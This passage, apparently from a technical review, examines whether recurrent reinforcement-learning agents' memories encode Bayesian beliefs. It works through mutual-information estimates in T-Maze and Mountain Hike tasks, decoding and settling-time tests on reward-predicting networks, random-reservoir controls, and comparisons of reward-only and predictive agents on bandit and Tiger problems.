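1. Collect 10,000 pairs, each with a memory state and the belief at the same moment.
2. Shuffle the pairs, so that each memory state now sits beside a belief from some other moment.
3. Train a separate network F to score pairs, maximizing the average of F over the true pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^F over the shuffled pairs.

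If memory and belief are unrelated, F cannot tell true pairs from shuffled ones and the result is near zero. With exact averages, no choice of F can push the result above the true mutual information, so the estimate is a lower bound. (It comes out in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.)

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) notes that MINE no longer gives a strict lower bound when its second average is estimated from a finite sample. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that under some conditions the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators failed basic checks, such as whether their estimates obey the rule that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

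In the mountain environments, position is continuous and the exact belief is intractable, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of guessed states called particles. The filter draws the particles from the starting distribution and weights each one by how probable it makes the first observation. At every later step, it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, moves each by a random draw from the true transition probabilities, and weights them again by the new observation. More probable states end up with more particles or heavier ones. The estimator processes the whole set with a network whose output does not depend on the order of the particles. Only the researchers need T and O to run the filter, and the agent never sees the particles.

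### The T-Maze

The T-Maze is a corridor that ends in a junction, with a treasure in one of the two arms. The first observation indicates which arm. After that, the agent observes only "corridor" until it reaches the junction, where it must remember the first observation to turn toward the treasure. The treasure gives a reward of 4, and a wrong turn or a bump into a wall gives −0.1.

A corridor of length 50 has 51 squares, counting the junction, and two possible layouts, which makes 102 environment states before the end. The optimal policy visits them equally often, so the entropy of the belief is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The estimated information reached about 6.5 bits in the best networks. It rose during training along with the return, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximal return. On both measures, the BRC and nBRC did best and the LSTM did poorly.

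With a corridor of length 100, the ceiling is 7.66 bits, and the best networks reached about 7. Both the LSTM and the GRU had trouble here, and the information in the GRU's memory rose more slowly than in the other cells. The MGU overtook the BRC in average return after 2,000 episodes, and in information too. Networks again needed at least 5 bits to reach the maximal return.

Another test used a stochastic maze of length 50, in which the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. Under the best policies, the agent's memory held at least 4.5 bits of information about the belief. The table gives the correlation between this information and return for the three mazes and the two mountain environments.

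| Environment | Linear correlation, all cells | Lowest single cell | Highest single cell | Rank correlation, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73 (LSTM) | 0.93 (nBRC) | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36 (LSTM) | 0.69 (BRC) | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze | 0.55 | 0.29 (LSTM) | 0.80 (GRU) | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43 (BRC) | 0.74 (LSTM) | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.30 (MGU) | 0.67 (LSTM) | 0.62 |

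### What the bits in the maze are about

In the two deterministic mazes, the correct belief is always certain, because the first observation reveals the layout and counting moves gives the position. A network with 6.5 bits has therefore remembered the maze and its position in it, but has never needed to represent a probability between 0 and 1.

Tracking this belief is also unusually easy. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, show that when transitions are deterministic, a linear memory can reproduce the logarithm of the belief exactly, given a suitable encoding of the inputs. In the simplest case, where no two states lead to the same next state, prediction moves each state's probability to the next state, and the update adds the log-likelihood of the observation. The Tiger counter is an example in which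 the state stays the same, so prediction changes nothing. This fails when transitions are random, because prediction must add probabilities from several states, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the T-Maze as an example of a benchmark with deterministic transitions.

The agent doesn't need most of the information to choose its actions. The optimal policy is to go right until the junction and then turn towards the treasure, so the agent only has to remember the layout and whether it has reached the junction. Such a memory would hold about 1.1 bits about the belief. An agent that remembered its position perfectly but forgot the layout would hold 5.67 bits, which is above the 5-bit threshold, but it would have to guess at the junction and would take the wrong turn half of the time.

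The successful networks probably held so much more than 1.1 bits because they were learning values. With the discount factor of 0.98, the right action is worth 4 at the junction, 3.92 one square before it, and 1.46 at the start of a 50-square corridor. Every corridor square looks the same, so a network can only get these values right by keeping track of its position. The 5-bit threshold is therefore specific to these networks and this training method, and the maze itself does not require it.

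The objection that the belief is always certain does not apply to the stochastic maze. After 20 attempts to go right, an agent has advanced about 14 squares on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3, so a correct belief about its position is spread over several squares. But the layout is still certain, and although the uncertainty about position changes the values, the best action is still to go right until the junction comes into view.

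### The mountain

In Mountain Hike, the agent starts at a known point on a square map 2 units wide and tries to reach the summit while staying on high ground. Each move covers 0.1 units, with random error of standard deviation 0.05 in each direction. The agent observes only its altitude relative to the summit, with noise. If it only counted its moves, its position error after 16 moves would have a standard deviation of 0.2 along each axis, twice the radius of the target area. The altitude readings can reduce this error, but many places have the same altitude, so the agent has to combine the readings with its record of where it has been heading.

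The Varying Mountain Hike adds a second unknown, the direction the agent faces at the start. This is north, south, east or west with equal probability, and the agent's moves are relative to it. The agent has to work out the direction by moving and seeing how the altitude changes. Of the environments in the main experiments, this is the best test of Bayesian updating, because the belief starts out spread over several possibilities, noisy evidence changes it gradually, and the right action depends on the updated belief.

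Information and return rose together in both versions. In Mountain Hike, the best policies averaged clearly more information than the rest, but the rank correlation was only 0.30 over all cells and 0.14 for the GRU alone. In the Varying Mountain Hike, return increased sharply as information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, and the LSTM and BRC had the lowest information and return.

It's hard to say how close 4.5 bits comes to the full belief. In the deterministic mazes, the estimates nearly reach a known upper limit. Lambrechts and colleagues expect the estimator to be about as tight elsewhere, but they acknowledge that this would be difficult to verify in continuous spaces. It's also unclear from the total what the information is about. Direction accounts for at most 2 bits, so a network could reach 4.5 bits by recording its position well and its direction poorly.

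### Noisier policies

The correlations are also weak evidence because the researchers measured information on the histories that each agent's own policy produced. Suppose a poorly trained agent in the T-Maze keeps walking into the wall at the start. It experiences only two environment states, so its memory can hold at most 1 bit about the belief, however good that memory is. Once training gets it moving down the corridor, that maximum rises towards 6.67 bits. Some of the rise in information, and some of its correlation with return, could therefore come from the agent visiting more states rather than from better memory.

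In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested whether the memory still tracked the belief on histories unlike those of the learned policy. They took GRU agents at different stages of training and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their actions with random ones. The amount of information in the memory about the belief rose during training at every level, including when all actions were random.

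The last case is the most informative because, when all the actions are random, the histories and beliefs have the same distributions at the start and end of training. Only the memory has changed, so the rise must reflect what the network learned, apart from error in the estimator. The appendix is therefore better evidence than the main correlations, although it covers only one kind of cell.

The noisier the policy, the less information the memory held. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that what the network learned "generalises reasonably well". They suggest this is because estimating values generally takes a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does, and because exploration had exposed the networks to varied histories. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because a noisier policy also changes which states the agent visits and therefore how much there is to know. The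 test also left the environment unchanged, so it doesn't cover agents whose sensors or movements have changed since training.

### A belief or a copy of the history

Mutual information has the same weakness as decoding, because a memory that merely stored the history would also pass the test. For the Tiger agents, the correct belief after two growls is 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03, with an entropy of 1.56 bits. The counter takes three values and holds all 1.56 bits about the belief. The leaky memory takes four values, because it distinguishes left-right from right-left, and it also holds all 1.56 bits, so mutual information does not fall when a memory keeps the order of the growls.

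The measure also does not depend on the memory's format. Scrambling a memory reversibly leaves the information unchanged, even if the layers that choose the action can no longer use it. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of feeding a particle filter's belief to an agent on eight tasks, and finds that preserving the belief accurately does not guarantee that the agent can act well on it.

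Lambrechts and colleagues reason that because the memory carries information about the belief and the network updates it at every step, the network "implements a filter". This is true only in the broad sense in which every recurrent network implements one. Their measurements support the claim that the belief can be recovered from memory. But they did not test whether the memory changes as the belief changes, or whether the agent's actions depend on the part of the memory that encodes the belief. The paper also lacks a separate comparison with untrained networks, which matters because *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that beliefs can be decoded from random networks as well.

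### Variables that do not matter

One experiment counts against a complete recording. The researchers added one or four extra variables to the environment, each drifting at random, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each at every step. The extra variables did not affect rewards or anything else. An exact Bayes filter would track them just as it tracks the rest of the environment state, and a complete recording would include all their readings.

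In both the T-Maze and Mountain Hike, the GRU agents' memory gained information about the belief over the original variables during training and lost information about the belief over the extra, irrelevant ones. The other cells generally followed the same pattern, except for the BRC in the maze. Its information about the belief over the extra variables did not fall, even when there was only one. With four extra variables, its information about the belief over the original variables did not rise, and its return stayed low.

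These agents tend to keep the part of the belief that helps them predict reward and to lose some of the rest, so the claim that they keep the full belief is too strong. With four extra variables in the maze, however, the GRU's memory still held more information about the irrelevant belief than about the relevant one. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the high entropy of the extra variables. The memory could also hold such information without doing any filtering. With the drift and sensor error used here, the exact Bayesian estimate soon settles into giving 62% of the weight to the newest reading and 38% to the previous estimate, so a memory that held only a trace of the latest reading would still carry a good deal of information about this belief.

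As the grid agent with two nodes showed, an agent can lose part of the belief and still act optimally. *Informed POMDP* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, defines a summary of the history as sufficient for optimal control if some policy that uses only the summary earns as much as the best policy that uses the whole history. Under this definition, any optimal agent's memory is sufficient, even if it leaves out part of the belief. The GRU in the maze kept more than the minimum that Leeftink and colleagues describe, since the agent's position counted as relevant. Its information about the relevant variables also kept rising, and its information about the others kept falling, long after its policy had become optimal. Better actions cannot explain this late change, but it may have happened because the network was still adjusting its value estimates.

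### Agents trained by policy gradient

All of these results come from agents that learn values. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust action probabilities directly, making an action more likely after a given history if it led to a good return. Lambrechts and colleagues left such agents to future work and expected similar results, because the value function of a policy approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. That argument is plausible for a network that estimates values but weaker for a separate network that only chooses actions, which in the T-Maze could succeed with the 1.1-bit memory. Lambrechts's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes both training rules. The Q-learning network has to output a value for each action, whereas the policy network has to output only a probability.

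In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The agents saw a target for 0.3 seconds and then had to steer to it from memory, using only noisy readings of their own speed to track how far they had gone. Training did not reward accurate beliefs. The ideal method for this task is a Kalman filter, a form of the Bayes filter that weights its prediction and its observation by their reliability.

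The agents that came closest to this had a recurrent module followed by a module without memory, so only the first could store past information. Their internal estimate gave more weight to the more reliable of two sources of evidence. Their beliefs also stayed accurate when the researchers pushed them off course or changed how strongly the controls moved them, while agents with less specialized modules generalized worse. This is closer to a test of the update claim than mutual information is, because it examines how the memory combines evidence. It also shows that agents trained for the same reward can form better or worse beliefs depending on their architecture.

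Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues, in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that training settings also affect how agents respond to surprising evidence. Their recurrent agents, trained with a policy-gradient method, moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by an unseen helicopter. In one condition the helicopter sometimes jumped to a new place, so a surprising drop was a reason to move the bucket a long way. In the other it drifted slowly and an occasional bag fell at random, so the agent should have ignored a surprising drop. Agents trained with a discount factor of 0.95 made this distinction, but those trained with 0.5 moved the bucket too little in the first condition and too much in the second. The test measured behaviour, so it does not show whether the memory held a poor belief or the agent made poor use of a good one.

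Zhao and colleagues gave some agents the exact belief, computed by a Bayes filter, and made others learn a linear memory from reward. The agents moved around a ring of 12 positions with noisy beacons and were trained by proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method. The agents with the exact belief earned the most reward, even when the learned memory had 256 numbers and the belief only 12. The learned memories were therefore less useful than the Bayes filter, but the comparison does not show how much of the belief they contained.

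*Echo of Bayes* comes closest to repeating the original measurement. It fits probes to the memory states of trained recurrent agents in two environments where the experimenter knows the true state. In both, the probes reconstruct belief distributions that closely match the correct ones. These reconstructions show which probabilities can be recovered from memory, while mutual information gives only a total in bits. But as with high mutual information, a probe can succeed when the memory stores only the agent's history, because the belief can be computed from that history.

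## Reward-predicting networks and the untrained control

A probe can recover the belief from a trained network for reasons unrelated to its training. One way to check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Jay Hennig and colleagues did this in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), and also tested the network's memory without a probe. Their networks predict how much reward is coming but choose no actions, and the tasks are small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact belief.

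### Two tasks with an odour and a reward

The main tasks come from an earlier experiment by Starkweather and colleagues, in which mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one version, but in the other the experimenters left it out on 10% of trials without any signal. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds and described both versions with 25 environment states. Fourteen states cover the steps from the odour to the latest possible reward, and eleven cover the pause before the next odour. The belief is therefore a list of 25 probabilities.

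When the reward always comes, the correct belief is always certain. The memory only has to track the time since the last odour or reward, as in the deterministic mazes. The omission task is a better test of Bayesian updating, because the absence of a reward is evidence that none is coming. Right after the odour, the probability that a reward is coming is 0.9. If none arrives, the probability falls to 0.79 after two seconds, about one third after 2.6 seconds, and zero after 2.8 seconds.

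Hennig and colleagues chose these tasks because recordings of the mice's dopamine neurons already existed. Dopamine activity resembles a reward prediction error, the quantity that drives temporal-difference (TD) learning:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here V is the value (the predicted sum of discounted future rewards), V′ is the prediction one step later, and r is the reward received. The mice's dopamine response was smaller for late rewards than for early ones when the reward always came, but larger for late rewards when it was sometimes omitted. A TD learner with the correct belief shows the same pattern in its prediction errors. This is because the reward becomes more predictable as the deadline approaches if it is never omitted, but if it is sometimes omitted, a late reward arrives when the belief gives it a low probability.

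Researchers had taken such recordings as a sign that the brain first calculates a belief, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, and then learns values from it. Hennig and colleagues doubted this because exact beliefs are as hard for an animal to calculate as for any other learner. They asked whether a network that learned only to predict value would make the same errors.

The researchers trained 12 networks on each task. Each network had a GRU memory, with 50 units in the main experiment, and a linear readout that turned the memory state into a value. Its only inputs were the odour and the reward, and training adjusted all its weights to reduce δ². For comparison, the researchers built a "Belief model" that used the exact belief in place of the memory and learned only the readout. After training, the networks' prediction errors were nearly identical to the Belief model's, so a match with dopamine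 recordings is not enough to establish that the brain calculates beliefs explicitly.

### Three tests of the memory

To see what information the memories held, Hennig and colleagues first fitted a linear regression to predict the belief from the memory state. They scored it on new trials by R², the share of the belief's variance that the regression accounts for.

| Task | R² before training | R² after training |
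|---|---|---|
| Reward always given | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Reward omitted on 10% of trials | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Training the networks to predict a single number improved how well a linear regression could decode 25 probabilities from them. But the untrained networks already reached more than half of each final score, and after training the regression still left about a third of the variance unexplained. However, a linear regression can do little of the inference itself, unlike the neural network that Mikulik and colleagues used to translate memory states.

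The second test was to decode the true state of the environment. The decoder assigned a probability to each of the 25 states, and its score was the average log-probability it gave the true one. Over many trials, no decoder that uses only the history can score higher than the exact belief, so the belief's score is the ceiling. Decoders fitted to trained networks came close to this ceiling and easily outperformed those fitted to the same networks before training.

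Both of these tests cover one moment at a time, whereas the third measured how the memory changes while no odour or reward arrives. Once a minimum time has passed in the pause between trials, the next odour is equally likely at every step, so a correct belief stays constant until the odour comes. Hennig and colleagues call this constant belief a fixed point. After an odour in the omission task, the belief should leave the fixed point and return to it after step 14, the last possible reward time. After a reward, it should return sooner, just after step 10, when the minimum pause ends.

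The researchers put each network at its fixed point, gave it one odour or one reward, and counted the steps until its memory state returned there. They call these counts the odour memory and the reward memory. Networks trained on the omission task mostly returned soon after step 14. Every network trained without omissions had a longer odour memory than every network trained with them. This fits the difference between the tasks, because a network that always receives its reward by step 14 is never trained on what to do when the reward is still missing at step 15. In both tasks, every trained network had a longer odour memory than reward memory, as the belief does. The untrained networks did not show this difference.

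This comes closer to testing the update claim, but it covers only part of the update. A memory that worked as a plain timer, resetting 15 steps after an odour, would pass without representing anything like the fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.79. The settling times are good evidence that training fitted the memory to the task's timing, but the decoding scores are still needed as evidence about the probabilities in between.

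### Two units are enough to predict value

Hennig and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes, from 2 units to 100, on the omission task. The 2-unit networks learned to predict value, and their errors matched those of the Belief model, but the regression recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks, and the true state was harder to decode. The researchers conclude that a network does not need a belief-like memory to predict value, and that it develops one only when it has enough units.

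Some of this is due to the geometry of the test. A linear readout of two numbers can only produce points on a plane in the 25-dimensional space of beliefs, so a low R² was unavoidable. Two numbers can still hold a lot of information. When rewards always come, for example, the belief takes only 25 values, and a two-unit memory could place each at its own point on a curve, where a nonlinear decoder could tell them apart. Even the smallest trained networks had the longer odour memory. The result is therefore strong evidence that value prediction does not require a linearly readable belief, but it does not show how much of the belief a small network holds in another form.

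### Why random networks pass the decoding tests

The scores before training come from networks with ordinary starting weights. Hennig and colleagues then tested how well random networks could do with more carefully scaled weights. They drew the recurrent weights at random, multiplied them by a number called the gain, which controls how long the response to an input lasts, and froze them. They used TD learning to train only the linear readout. With a suitable gain, these networks predicted value almost as well as fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine patterns. The researchers could also decode the belief and the true state from them.

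This method is called reservoir computing, and it works because a random network responds to each input with many different time courses. Suppose one unit jumps to 1 at the odour and then halves at every step, while another also jumps to 1 but keeps 80% of its activity at every step. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0 at the odour, 0.3 one step later and 0.39 after two steps. The difference then shrinks, so it peaks two steps after the odour, although both units peak at the odour itself. With dozens of units, a fitted readout can combine the time courses into a signal that peaks at step 8 or step 12, or into one that follows the value or a probability in the belief. The recurrent network needs no training on the task for this, as long as its traces of past inputs last long enough and differ from one another.

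This is the reservoir effect already seen in the untrained bandit agents. Settling times, which don't depend on a fitted decoder, showed that the random networks behaved differently from the belief. In the random networks that predicted value best, the response to an odour took around 200 steps to die away, compared with 15 for the belief in the omission task. The response to a reward lasted about as long as the response to an odour, so the average difference between odour memory and reward memory was zero.

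The random networks' slow settling did not make their predictions bad, because the readout could learn to ignore the leftover activity. In a random network only the readout is fitted to the task, and the slow settling is evidence that in a trained network the memory is partly fitted to it too.

Reservoirs also work well only under some conditions. In *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network*, Tsurumi, Kato and colleagues (2025) trained smaller and simpler networks with a learning rule meant to be more biologically plausible. As a control, they left the memory random and trained only the readout. The control networks predicted value worse than the trained ones at every size from 5 to 40 units. They also failed to develop the expected difference between early and late rewards in simplified versions of the two odour tasks. Tsurumi and colleagues attribute these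 problems partly to activity left over from earlier trials, which made the same odour lead to a different memory state each time.

They also used a stricter control, shuffling the weights of a trained network to keep their sizes but destroy their arrangement. Shuffled networks did somewhat better than fully random ones but worse than trained ones, so training had done more than give the weights suitable sizes.

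### Other odour tasks and new recordings

Hennig and colleagues repeated their analysis on another mouse experiment, by Babayan and colleagues, in which rewards came in blocks of five trials. The rewards in a block were either all small or all ten times larger, and nothing else indicated which kind of block it was. The belief now had 44 probabilities. The networks again matched the Belief model's errors and did better than untrained networks on both decoding tests.

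The dynamics only partly matched those of an exact belief. Between trials, an exact belief would stay at one resting place in a small-reward block and at another in a large-reward block, however long the pause. The example network seemed to have both resting places, but when the researchers left it without input for long enough, its memory drifted from the large-reward one to the small-reward one. The two stayed distinct for 65 steps, the longest pause in the training data, so training had never required the network to retain the block for longer.

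In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of network to new dopamine recordings. Their mice learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. When the experimenters added free water at other times, the dopamine response to the odour fell, but it fell much less when another odour preceded the extra water. In TD terms, the response is the jump in value when the odour arrives, and free water makes the jump smaller by raising the value before the odour.

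A hand-built belief model explained these results if it divided the pause between trials into an early part and a late part. The networks also reproduced the results, although they received only the odours and rewards. Their memories settled to a fixed point between trials and were more belief-like in networks with more units. In every network that predicted the weaker response to the odour, a linear decoder recovered the probability of being in the early part of the pause with an R² of at least 0.57.

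These matches make it plausible that an animal could acquire something like a belief by learning to predict reward, but they do not show that brains do so. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes direct manipulations of dopamine and concludes that dopamine did not cause the animals' belief updates. The paper proposes that the cortex learns to infer the environment state by predicting observations, and that reward learning then attaches values and actions to that state. Hennig and colleagues suggest applying their dynamical test to the cortex. If cortical memory works like a trained network, its response to an odour should last longer when rewards always come than when some are missing, but if it works like a reservoir, the response should be much the same in both tasks.

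### When the network has to act

In all these tasks, the animal or network has no influence on what happens next. The value is then a linear function of the belief:

V = Σₛ b(s) V(s)

A network with a linear readout can predict value perfectly if its memory contains the belief in linear form, so these tasks are a good place to look for beliefs in a network's memory. When an agent can choose its actions, value is no longer linear in the belief. In the Tiger problem with one step left, an agent that knows where the tiger is can earn 10, whichever door hides it. An agent with a belief of 0.5 can do no better than listen, for a reward of −1, although the average of the two certain cases is 10. Hennig and colleagues also expect that an agent that chooses its actions may form poor beliefs about parts of the environment it rarely visits.

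*Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares trained and random memories in a task with actions. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and at some point switches to a safe one. The agent earns a reward for acting in the safe state, but acting too early ends the trial without a reward. At every step the agent receives a "go" or a "no-go" signal. The signal is always "go" in the safe state and is "go" with probability θ in the unsafe state. This probability stays the same for a block of trials and then changes without warning.

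A "no-go" proves that the state is still unsafe, so the agent has to count the "go" signals since the last "no-go". How many it needs depends on θ. Suppose the state has a one-in-ten chance of becoming safe at each step. After three "go" signals in a row, the probability that it is safe is 0.87 if θ is 0.3, but only 0.45 if θ is 0.7. With θ at 0.7, it takes seven signals to reach 0.87. Since θ is unknown, a Bayesian agent must keep a joint belief about the state and θ.

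Schwarcz and colleagues trained ten LSTM agents on reward, and these earned nearly as much as the Bayesian agent. Under Bayes' rule, a "no-go" that ends a long run of "go" signals should raise the estimate of θ, because it reveals that the whole run was false. A running average of the signals would fall instead. To test for this rise, the researchers gave the trained agents a fixed sequence of such signals and prevented them from acting during it. The part of the memory that tracked θ barely moved during most of the "go" signals and then rose after the "no-go", though over several steps rather than at once. This is better evidence for the update claim than settling times are, because it shows which way a particular observation changes the estimate.

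For the control, they froze a random memory and trained only the readout.

| | Trained memory | Random memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in decoding the true state | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| R² in decoding θ | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Share of output variance explained by a leaky average of the signals | 74% | 99% |
| Waiting time when θ is high | longer | shorter |

The decoding scores are almost the same, yet the agents with random memories performed badly and changed their waiting time in the wrong direction. The scores are averages over all the steps of a trial, many of which are easy. The random memory failed after several "go" signals in a row, which is when the agent has to decide. A leaky average that keeps 80% of its old value at each step rises by 0.2 at the first "go" signal after a long silence, but by less than 0.03 at the tenth, so the value of such a memory is almost the same after ten signals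 as after eleven.

Schwarcz and colleagues also gave the random-memory agents the value of θ. The agents then waited longer when θ was high, as they should, but their timing was so erratic that they still earned less than the trained agents. Not knowing θ had therefore been only part of the problem. Their memory also could not keep count reliably.

These failures seem to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose agents with frozen random memories roughly matched fully trained ones on many POMDPs. But Schwarcz and colleagues relied more on the untrained memory, because they trained only a linear readout, while Wang and colleagues trained the layers around the memory. The safe-or-unsafe task also depends on counting, and Wang and colleagues mention that earlier frozen memories had failed at counting.

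## Agents that must seek information: Tiger and oracle bandits

In the odour tasks, the network received evidence regardless of what it did. In other tasks, an agent must give up some reward to get the information it needs. Kuo and colleagues included several such tasks when they compared recurrent agents with exact Bayesian solutions. They also tested whether an agent forms a better belief when its memory learns to predict what happens next instead of learning from reward.

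### Two agents with matching layers

Both agents have a recurrent layer of 256 units, which receives the latest observation, the latest reward and the previous action. This layer's activity is the memory state. The layer feeds a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, and a policy network chooses actions from the bottleneck's activity. In the reward-only agent, which follows the RL² design of Duan and colleagues, an actor-critic method trains all the layers together.

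In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and bottleneck are the encoder of a variational autoencoder. This kind of network compresses its input into a probability distribution over a few numbers and learns by making predictions from samples of that distribution. Half of the bottleneck's units give the means of the distribution and the other half give its variances. Two decoders receive a sample m and the agent's action a, and predict the next observation o′ and the next reward r′. Training maximizes the average of

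log p(o′ | m, a) + log p(r′ | m, a) − 0.01 · KL(q_now ‖ q_before)

where q_now is the current distribution and q_before is the one from the previous step. The first two terms favour accurate predictions. The third is a penalty for changing the distribution, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough. Kuo and colleagues liken this to Bayesian filtering, but the penalty leaves out the filter's prediction step.

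The predictive agent's policy network also learns from reward, but its gradient stops at the bottleneck. Reward can therefore affect the memory only indirectly, by changing the agent's actions and thus the histories that the encoder receives. The bottleneck holds a distribution by construction, but over variables that the network learned, so experiments still have to test whether it matches the belief over environment states.

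### Six kinds of task

Kuo and colleagues chose tasks for which they could calculate both the belief and the best policy.

| Task | Steps | What the agent cannot observe | What a correct belief requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 40 | Each arm's fixed odds | Counting pulls and payoffs |
| Dynamic bandit | 300 | Which of two odds each arm has now | Weighing results and allowing for switches |
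| Tiger | 20–30 | Which door hides the tiger | Weighing growls that are 80% or 70% accurate |
| Dynamic Tiger | 30–40 | The same, but the tiger can move | Weighing growls and trusting old ones less |
| Oracle bandit | 6 | Which of ten arms pays best | Interpreting one informative payoff |
| Latent goal cart | 30 | Whether the goal is at +1 or −1 | Combining noisy readings of distance |

In the dynamic bandit, suppose an arm gives a reward 90% of the time in its good state and 10% in its bad state, and switches state with probability 0.1 at each step. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the arm is good, one reward raises the belief to 0.9. If the agent then stops pulling the arm, the belief falls to 0.82, then 0.76, and gradually approaches 0.5. In one version, the second arm switches state with probability 0.5 at each step, so the correct belief about its next state is 0.5 whatever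 the last result was.

The cart task has a continuous action, the cart's velocity. The reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, plus noise. Both goals are equally far from the midpoint of the track, so an agent there has to move before it can learn anything from the reward.

In the dynamic game, the tiger stays behind its door with probability 0.9 at each step and switches with probability 0.1. (A figure caption in the paper gives 0.9 as the probability of switching, but the transition probabilities in the appendix show it is the probability of staying.) Before each new growl, the prediction step moves a belief of b to 0.1 + 0.8b, so even an endless run of growls from one side leaves the agent with some doubt.

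| Sensor accuracy | Highest possible belief | Expected reward for opening a door if the tiger has not moved since the last growl | Expected reward if it has had one more chance to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.964 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
| 70% | 0.924 | +1.7 | −7.7 |

Opening a door is therefore barely worthwhile at 70% accuracy, and at either accuracy it loses reward on average if the tiger can move first.

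### Equal returns, different memories

Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the two-armed bandit, all three versions of the dynamic bandit, the static Tiger at both accuracies, the dynamic Tiger at 80% accuracy, and the cart. Only the predictive agent came close on the dynamic Tiger at 70% accuracy and the oracle bandit.

Kuo and colleagues then used state-machine simulation to compare the agents' internal states with the Bayesian ones. Unlike Mikulik and colleagues, they let the Bayes-optimal agent generate the histories. The table gives some of the mean squared errors, in hundredths, on scales that differ between tasks. The errors in the last two columns are low only if histories with the same belief have nearly the same bottleneck.

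| Task | Belief from memory state: reward-only | Belief from memory state: predictive | Bottleneck from belief: reward-only | Bottleneck from belief: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 1.19 | 0.71 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, symmetric | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 7.10 | 2.30 |
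| Oracle bandit | 0.51 | 0.14 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.64 | 0.19 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The belief is easy to recover from the reward-only agent's memory state. Even on the hardest dynamic Tiger, where this agent fell short, the error was 0.03 hundredths, which means that the estimated probability was typically off by about 0.02. The memory contained the evidence about the tiger, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the poor return. Because of the reservoir effect, however, accurate recovery is weak evidence that training produced a belief.

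The bottleneck is better evidence, because it has only four units in the Tiger tasks and no obvious way to store a long recording. Untrained bottlenecks did badly on the two-armed bandit. On the static Tiger at 80%, the error in recovering the belief from the trained bottleneck was 0.08 for the reward-only agent and 0.31 for the predictive one. The reward-only agent had therefore passed a slightly more accurate belief to its policy.

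In the other direction, the predictive agent's bottleneck was easier to reconstruct from the belief on every task in the table, while the reward-only agent's bottleneck varied between histories with the same belief. Both agents' bottlenecks were the same size, so a small bottleneck alone does not remove this variation. Comparing the errors requires some caution because they depend on the scale of the activity. Halving all of an agent's bottleneck values would cut its error to a quarter without making the memory more compact.

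The extra variation in the reward-only agent often had little effect on its actions. On the dynamic Tiger at 80%, Kuo and colleagues replaced each agent's bottleneck with one estimated from the belief, then measured how much the agent's return differed from the Bayesian agent's. The difference was almost the same for the reward-only agent (0.0201) and the predictive one (0.0199).

The predictive agent's memory state was also not reliably more compact. On the two-armed bandit, the error in reconstructing the recurrent layer from the belief was 21.4 for the predictive agent and 11.4 for the reward-only agent. On the dynamic Tiger at 80%, it was 14.4 for the predictive agent and 29.5 for the reward-only agent. The recurrent layer carries information to the next step, and the bottleneck only summarizes that layer. A close match between the bottleneck and the belief therefore does not show that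 the network computes each new belief from the previous one.

### Why the oracle is worth its price

In the oracle bandit, one of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5 on every pull. The other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target. On the first pull, the oracle is the worst arm for immediate reward, because it gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten.

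| Strategy | Expected total over six pulls |
|---|---|
| Pull the oracle, then choose among the ten arms at random | 7.55 |
| Choose among the ten arms at random throughout | 8.4 |
| Try the ten arms in turn and stay with the target once found | 14.4 |
| Pull the oracle, then pull the target five times | 25.55 |

These totals leave out the discount factor of 0.95, which lowers the last two to 12.4 and 22.0. Consulting the oracle lowers the reward from the first pull by 0.85 but spares the agent a search that fails 40% of the time. It is worth consulting even with two pulls left, but never on the last pull.

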